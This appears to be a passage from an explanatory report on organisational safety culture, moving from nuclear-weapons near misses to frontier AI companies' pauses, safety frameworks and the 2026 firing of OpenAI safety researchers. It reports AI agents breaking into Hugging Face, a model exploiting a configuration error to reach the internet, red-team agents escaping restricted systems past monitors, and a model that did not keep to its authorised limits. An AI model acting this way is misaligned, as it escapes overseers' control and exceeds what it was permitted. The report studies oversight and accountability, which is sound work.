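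Sagan also found that safety was one goal among several. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, wanted to keep armed aircraft in the air at all times, and military leaders resisted when the defence secretary tried to end the flights after a crash in Spain in 1966. The flights stopped only after the Thule crash. By Sagan's account, commands protected their reputations by playing down incidents in reports to their superiors and blaming individual operators for system faults. Classification then kept the details from other units that could have learned from them. He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, but that Perrow had paid too little attention to organisational self-interest.

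La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had invented the theory he was testing. He said the Berkeley group had asked how certain organisations worked so reliably, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. He regarded the two bodies of work as complementary. His description of the group's fieldwork is fair, but a manager who wants to copy a high-reliability organisation has to assume that its habits prevent accidents.

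The near misses can't settle the argument, because both sides can cite the same incident. At Volk Field, a Berkeley researcher could point to the officer who stopped the aircraft, and Perrow could point to the wiring. The absence of an accidental detonation between 1945 and 1993 is limited evidence of safety, since even with a risk of 6 per cent a year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through those 48 years without one. Sagan's findings on secrecy depend less on that argument, because the documents show the gaps between what happened and what commands reported. However, he was looking for trouble, and his records can't show how often units reported their mistakes honestly.

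### Susan Silbey's objection to "culture"

Susan Silbey, an American sociologist, doubts that safety culture is a useful explanation. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she argued that people who talk about it usually mean the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, and leave out conflicts of interest and inequalities of power. For example, a company that cuts its maintenance budget and then sends mechanics on a course about safety attitudes is treating a dispute over money as a fault in the mechanics. Silbey also doubted that managers can engineer a culture, because people at different levels of an organisation want different things.

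Her argument has some support in Johnson's study of press releases, where the role of unions suggests that employees' power mattered more than anyone's awareness of safety.

The best reply is that a culture survey can help hold managers to account if it includes questions about them. In the reactor survey, the questions about employees' sense of personal responsibility were the least useful, because nearly everyone agreed with them and the answers were unrelated to most measures of performance. Questions about managers' commitment were more useful, as they had been in the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues. But a survey can hold managers to account only if somebody outside management can see the results and act on them. Power alone also doesn't easily explain why Thiokol's engineers, who later opposed the Challenger launch, had accepted the damage to the seals for years.

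### Which claims have the strongest evidence

The main claims about executive priorities and secrecy, from the best supported to the least, are these:

1. Official counts of injuries and errors miss many cases, and miss more where employees have reason to keep quiet. Researchers have checked the counts against medical and insurance records, and Edmondson's hospital study points the same way.
2. Financial and production pressure increases everyday injuries, and publicity reduces safety violations. Researchers could study changes that individual managers did not choose, such as a tax break, a rise in metal prices or a threshold for press releases.
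3. Employees have fewer injuries when managers visibly put safety first. Many surveys agree and Zohar's experiment supports them, but the effect is modest and part of the correlation may run the other way.
4. Hidden or lost warnings have contributed to disasters. Inquiries have documented this in several cases, such as the false explanation of the 1975 Leningrad reactor accident. Nobody knows how many organisations hide similar hazards without having a disaster, and it is often unclear whether disclosure would have prevented the ones that happened.
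5. Executives who put safety first make disasters less likely. The case histories make this plausible, but disasters are too rare for a direct test. If good leadership halved a yearly risk of 1 in 500, a researcher who followed 100 well-led plants and 100 others for ten years would expect one disaster in the first group and two in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

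## What AI companies' leaders reward and when they have held back

Executives choose between speed and caution far more often than disasters happen, and outsiders can study those choices. The leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, made several such choices in public in 2025 and 2026. Each choice is easier to judge if we know whether it came before or after something went wrong and what the company gave up.

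### Revenue, rivals and share sales

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances in detail in late October 2026, when it registered to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic has also agreed to pay Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing by 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so the contract would take more than half of its revenue at that rate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on his blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

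NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. If customers switch to a rival's better model, Anthropic's revenue falls but those fixed costs remain. Switching of this kind may have slowed its growth in the third quarter. If the published figures are right, quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though he noted that some people attribute it to seasonal effects.

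Even so, Anthropic was not short of money. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay SpaceXAI for about three and a half years. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting rules under which a rise in the company's own value counts as a loss on some of its financing. The research linking injuries to shortages of cash therefore doesn't apply well to Anthropic. Its leaders could afford to stop training for a few weeks, and had more reason to worry about falling behind than about the cost.

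The planned share sale adds to that worry. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would probably publish its own registration before Anthropic set a price, which would let investors compare the two companies. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that investors expected Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. David Hsu, a business professor quoted there, said the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

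Employees also have a stake in the price, because AI developers pay them partly in shares. Suppose an engineer's shares will be worth $3 million at the sale. If she reports a fault that delays the next model, and the delay lowers the price by 10 per cent, she loses $300,000. Few engineers would expect one report to lower the price that much, but every employee who might raise an alarm has some financial interest in a smooth launch.

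### Who can stop a training run or a release

Developers' safety frameworks, their published policies for handling catastrophic risks, describe who makes these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve such frameworks.

At OpenAI, staff report the results of a model's tests to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group recommends what to do, but executives can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the executives. Under the company's framework, the board may reverse their decision where necessary.

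In August 2026, OpenAI gave staff more junior than its leaders a role in deciding when to pause. Automated monitors now watch training runs in which its more capable models use tools such as web browsers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who feared danger.

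Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 gave these decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors and whose shares give it no financial stake. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to check other people's.

Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, reads the filing as giving Anthropic's founders joint control of a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary matters, and the power to overrule the Trust if employees support them. The founders could therefore resist shareholders who wanted faster releases, but other shareholders would find it hard to stop the founders from going too fast. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' interests against the responsible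 development of AI. That gives its directors a defence if they slow down, but gives them no guidance on when to do so.

Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is already publicly traded, so DeepMind's leaders answer to Google's executives and, through them, to Alphabet's board. Outsiders can't tell from the framework which of these people would halt a training run.

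At OpenAI and Anthropic, the first people who can refuse a release are executives who are also responsible for revenue. Lawrence Mulloy was in a similar position at NASA when he imposed a launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters and then waived it for flight after flight. Directors can step in, but they depend largely on executives to tell them about anything they should stop.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

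Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The size of a company's lead matters because a pause shrinks it. A company six months ahead can stop for two months and still be ahead, but one that is only a month ahead would fall behind. If the company that pauses is the more careful one, a less careful competitor may then have the most powerful models. Anthropic warned in its share filing that the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures similar to its own.

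This is a serious argument, but making the promise depend on a large lead removes most of its value. Developers at the frontier are often close together, so the condition will rarely be met. A company can also misjudge its lead, or find reasons to think it small when a pause would be expensive. The old promise set a limit in advance, like a written launch criterion, and did not depend on what competitors were doing.

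Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause about five months before the industry's most serious incidents of 2026, and no accident forced it to do so. The company faced little beyond some criticism, and it was freed from a commitment that could have greatly hurt its business. The withdrawal is good evidence that competition limits what leaders will promise, but weaker evidence about what they will do, because a company that has withdrawn such a promise may still pause.

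In a later revision of their study, Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had published extensive reasons for its change, whereas other companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Their most troubling example is xAI, as Musk's company was then known. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. The limits may have been badly chosen, but the sequence resembles NASA's waivers for the booster seals.

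### Warnings from people who left

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports his warning that OpenAI was pushing safety aside in favour of shiny products. He was not speaking in hindsight, since he gave the warning more than two years before OpenAI's serious incidents in 2026.

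David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and could not take enough care at that pace. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing OpenAI's approach to safety as "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

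Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its faults in use and then improving the safeguards. He argued, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, that trial and error makes occasional failures almost certain, and that the failures become more serious as systems become more capable. He thought people could irreversibly lose control of an AI system and would then have no chance to try again. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered safeguards used in nuclear power and aviation.

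OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

The reply answers part of the criticism, because OpenAI had already done both of the things it mentioned. But Robinson was criticizing a company that waits for problems to appear, and a pause after a failure is consistent with that. His examples were failures to contain AI models, which are clearer evidence of poor precautions than of executives choosing revenue over safety.

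People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, because satisfied employees tend to stay, as do some worried ones who want to keep their jobs and shares. Jacob Coxon's case helps a little with this problem because he had worked at two companies. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that when he left Anthropic in September 2026, he said neither it nor his former employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. If he is right, replacing one company's executives would not be enough, because the companies would still be competing.

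### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then checked each job individually before letting it resume.

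On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. According to the company's later account, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement and restarted on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause.

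OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack, not counting the cost of the pause. Anthropic will spend about that much every few hours under its contract with SpaceXAI.

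OpenAI took the August measures mainly in response to the attack on Hugging Face, but it gave a separate reason for some of them. On 7 August it had decided that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It therefore kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". The promise sounds stronger than Anthropic's revised policy because it doesn't mention competitors. But OpenAI decides what is unacceptable, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken its promise.

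The new safeguards failed within weeks. Around 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

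During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some escaped to the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for an agent to escape while hiding its activity from the monitors. It repaired the flaws, resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

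Both pauses show that OpenAI's leaders will give up training time after a failure, and the second uncovered faults that further training might have exposed in a more harmful way. The same kind of search during the first pause, in August, might have found the weaknesses before another model got out, although the company was rebuilding its security that month and may not have had a finished system to test.

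### The shelved model

The best evidence that OpenAI's leaders sometimes put safety first is their decision to postpone a next-generation model. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), relaying The Guardian, says that OpenAI did so after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests. The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. In the tests, it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

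In this case researchers raised a concern and executives acted on it before customers had the model. OpenAI also put itself at a competitive disadvantage by holding the model back while its main rival, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares. After Anthropic's filing, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available and expected this to last at least until OpenAI released version 6.2, though other people would rank the models differently.

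The decision still came after two escapes in three months. By then the public and politicians were paying attention, and a model that exceeded its instructions could have embarrassed OpenAI or harmed its customers soon after launch. Caution may therefore have served OpenAI's commercial interest, as it probably did for the operators of the reactors Hausman studied. Withholding a profitable model whose dangers customers were unlikely to notice would reveal more about a company's priorities.

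### Anthropic's pause and Amodei's call to slow down

Anthropic also paused some of its training. In a statement of 31 August, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause, this was a reaction, in this case to cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's own models that year. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier, but it did so here without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same.

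On 12 September, after that summer's incidents and shortly after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic committed unilaterally to one of the essay's proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz infers from the share filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because it thinks a slowdown is useful only if it covers the whole industry.

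According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in the same filing that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei could still be sincere in calling for a slowdown. A factory owner can support a law that makes every factory filter its smoke and still refuse to be the only one to install a filter, because he would bear the whole cost while his competitors undercut him. But the call required very little of Anthropic when Amodei made it, and would require a major sacrifice only if other companies accepted. An offer with a date and a number, such as training no larger model for six months if two named rivals did the same, would have been a better test of his sincerity.

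By late November the same conflict extended to unreleased models. Business Standard, citing Axios, reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether some of their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. Some questioned whether the companies should keep training more capable models before better safety methods existed. The claims come from unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check them. If they are accurate, employees were at least raising doubts before a release, and what the executives do with those models will be more informative than their September statements.

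### Grading the safety frameworks

Companies are hard to compare on pauses and resignations, which are single events. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against the same 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, with zero for a topic it didn't mention and a higher score for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". Two other researchers reviewed the scores.

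Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind got 20 and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could do much better with provisions that already exist.

Three of the criteria concern safety culture:

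- **Leadership commitment.** Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 each received 50 per cent, while Meta and Google DeepMind received 10.
- **Risk culture.** Nvidia received 75 per cent for promising to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work and to hold regular safety drills. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 or less.
- **Speaking up.** Anthropic and G42 received 90 per cent, partly for letting staff report breaches anonymously. OpenAI received 25 because its framework mentioned a policy for whistleblowers without promising to protect them from retaliation.

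The researchers stress that they marked companies' documents, not their conduct. xAI earned its 50 per cent for leadership partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", and got 75 per cent for speaking up. Yet it had released Grok 4 without a report on the model's test results, which it had committed to share. Marks can also be too low, since a company may take precautions that it never writes down. Anthropic's marks are for its policy of May 2025, which still included the pledge to pause. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

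Good marks may matter more as governments begin to enforce these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a release decision. But it gives company lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", as xAI did in several places before the law took effect.

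## Confidentiality inside AI companies and employees who raise concerns

A company's promise to protect employees who speak up is hardest to keep when those employees can't describe a danger without revealing a trade secret. This can easily happen at an AI company, because the feature that makes a model dangerous may also make it better than a rival's.

### What AI companies keep secret and why

Frontier AI developers guard their model designs and training methods, which rivals could copy for far less than they cost to develop. They also say little about what unreleased models can do, and often disclose few details of what goes wrong in internal tests. A company might withhold an account of how an AI agent escaped because it could help someone repeat the escape, or because it could embarrass the company.

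AI companies have reason to fear theft. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, they alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. They said he avoided notice by pasting the material into a notes app and saving it as PDFs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that in 2026 the authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging confidential meetings at OpenAI.

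On 29 September 2026, two US senators, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and prevent model theft. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

Confidentiality rules that protect an AI company's secrets from theft also limit what its safety staff can discuss with outsiders. A refinery technician can describe a leaking valve to an outside expert without revealing anything valuable to a competitor. But if an AI researcher suspects that a new architecture will make a model's reasoning harder to follow, the people best able to check may work at a non-profit or another AI company, and she can't ask them a useful question without describing the design. In October 2026 Anthropic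 agreed to let staff from METR, one such non-profit, work inside the company. It told employees to share information with them, except about model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak.

### Vested shares and the open letter of 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement). Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to the opinion article *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which calls for stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 after journalists reported them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company had never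 taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause.

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to:

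- stop using agreements that forbid criticism;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board and to regulators;
- support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed.

The letter's requests did not depend on who was right about the danger of AI. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity at 70 per cent, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had dismissed people with such fears as "doomers". A company needs to hear mistaken warnings too, because it can't tell which warnings are correct until someone has raised them.

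AI company employees have since become much more willing to criticise the industry openly. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. The 2024 letter accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, but it did not settle what should happen when a safety concern is about a trade secret. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was mainly about this question.

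### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three wanted people to remain able to read AI models' reasoning. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Investigators can read it to find out what an agent was trying to do, as OpenAI's investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should keep chains of thought readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

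By the summer of 2026, some AI company employees were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel and then helped write a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared this second proposal with Greenblatt. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets first.

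Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for that work, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR was getting too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

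On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but he also worried that it might start a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, the company summoned the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and fired them.

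### What is agreed, disputed and unpublished

Both sides agree on much of this sequence. OpenAI's leaders also say they support the researchers' main recommendation, an industry-wide commitment to keep models open to monitoring.

They disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Each researcher also describes being given a different reason:

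- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.
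- **Wang** says the reason she heard was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for her work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

OpenAI's public explanation of the firings became broader but no more specific. At first it said that the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). On 9 October it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had written about (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It then told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the violations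 went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and that access to the inbox was not itself the problem in Wang's case.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, what harm followed or whether the company found the source of the leak. The researchers say they received no written explanation. Companies often keep such details private, and OpenAI said that a public argument would not resolve anything. None of the three appears to have sued, so no court has examined the evidence.

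The most critical reading comes from people who help whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with outside evaluators or auditors. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but the argument relies largely on the researchers' own account of what they were told.

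The fact that the suspects were all critics also proves little. A leak about designs that are hard to monitor would lead investigators first to employees who had discussed such designs with outsiders, whether or not anyone wanted to silence them. Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence too. Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if someone steals the phone, but they also destroy the record that could have cleared Korbak.

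OpenAI may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the three had leaked information. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported Balesni as saying that part of him hoped the firings were just the result of a badly run investigation by paranoid, exhausted people. Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain on the public evidence, because OpenAI has said that the one thing she was told about was not in itself a problem.

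Wang wrote that the three were not the first to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Employees can't tell whether any of these cases was retaliation, and may be careful in case one was.

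### The letter and what followed

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to let in outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. They wrote that abrupt firings like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak later said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

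The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to pull back from METR, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This condition protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who tells Apollo about a problem that left no written trace can't count on the public hearing about it.

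### Legal protection for AI staff

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees like the ones it has for nuclear and aviation workers. Sayidali and her co-authors explain that the federal law protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Private-sector employees are generally protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as fraud, but an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law.

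In 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed at the most capable models. The European Union (EU) extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

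| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill, not yet law |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
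| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law on AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could allow theft |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | The employer, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | The employer or the government |

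SB 53 sets a high bar for reports of danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) pointed out that the incidents AI companies had disclosed by early November 2026 caused nothing on that scale. An OpenAI employee who had predicted only the Hugging Face attack might therefore have had no protection under this part of the law, unless she had good reason to think that the same weakness could lead to a catastrophe.

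SB 53 also leaves out employees whose work has nothing to do with risk, such as a programmer who sees a test result that managers have ignored. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports illegal conduct, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

The EU directive protects more people, but only when they report breaches of law. Neglecting a danger may still count as a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. It is less clear how much the directive helps an employee in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

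None of the three laws clearly protects a conversation with an outside researcher. METR and Redwood Research are neither regulators nor the employer, so SB 53 probably wouldn't cover Korbak's messages to Greenblatt, even if he was warning of a catastrophe. SB 53 might cover the warnings researchers gave inside OpenAI, and OpenAI would then face the same burden of proof as employers in nuclear power and aviation.

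Grassley's bill would fill some of these gaps. Its protections would not depend on a catastrophe, and companies could no longer use employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, far longer than nuclear and aviation workers get. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by asking for the Senate's unanimous consent.

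Few politicians or companies openly oppose protecting AI whistleblowers. A House package of AI bills, introduced in April, includes support for them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Anthropic included whistleblower protection in a federal bill it drafted. But bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would then have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

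### How to tell whether employees have gone quiet

The evidence that OpenAI's staff now say less is weak. It comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, who report what former colleagues have told them. These researchers are well placed to know, but they have a grievance, and they are more likely to hear from frightened colleagues than from contented ones.

The Axios report in November about doubts over unreleased models suggests that some staff still voice concerns. But people who talk anonymously to reporters may have given up on talking to their managers. The reactor survey suggested the same about employees who complained to the regulator.

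A better test would compare the number of safety concerns staff raise with the number of serious alerts from OpenAI's automated monitors. If concerns fell by half between September and November while alerts held steady, fear among staff would be a more likely explanation than safer models. A similar fall at Anthropic would suggest an industry-wide cause rather than the dismissals at OpenAI.

The outside assessors could also count how many employees agree to speak to them, and how many will do so only with a manager present. These counts would not have to reveal any trade secrets. They would be most informative for teams that worked with METR before October, because those teams have the most reason to see themselves in Korbak's position. An anonymous survey would also help if OpenAI published the response rate.

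### What would justify tight control

OpenAI could support its decision without publishing its secrets by letting an independent lawyer or retired judge examine the evidence and say whether each researcher had passed on protected information. If the reviewer found that one of them had given The Information the design of Astra, most people would accept that dismissal, whatever they thought of the researcher's views on safety.

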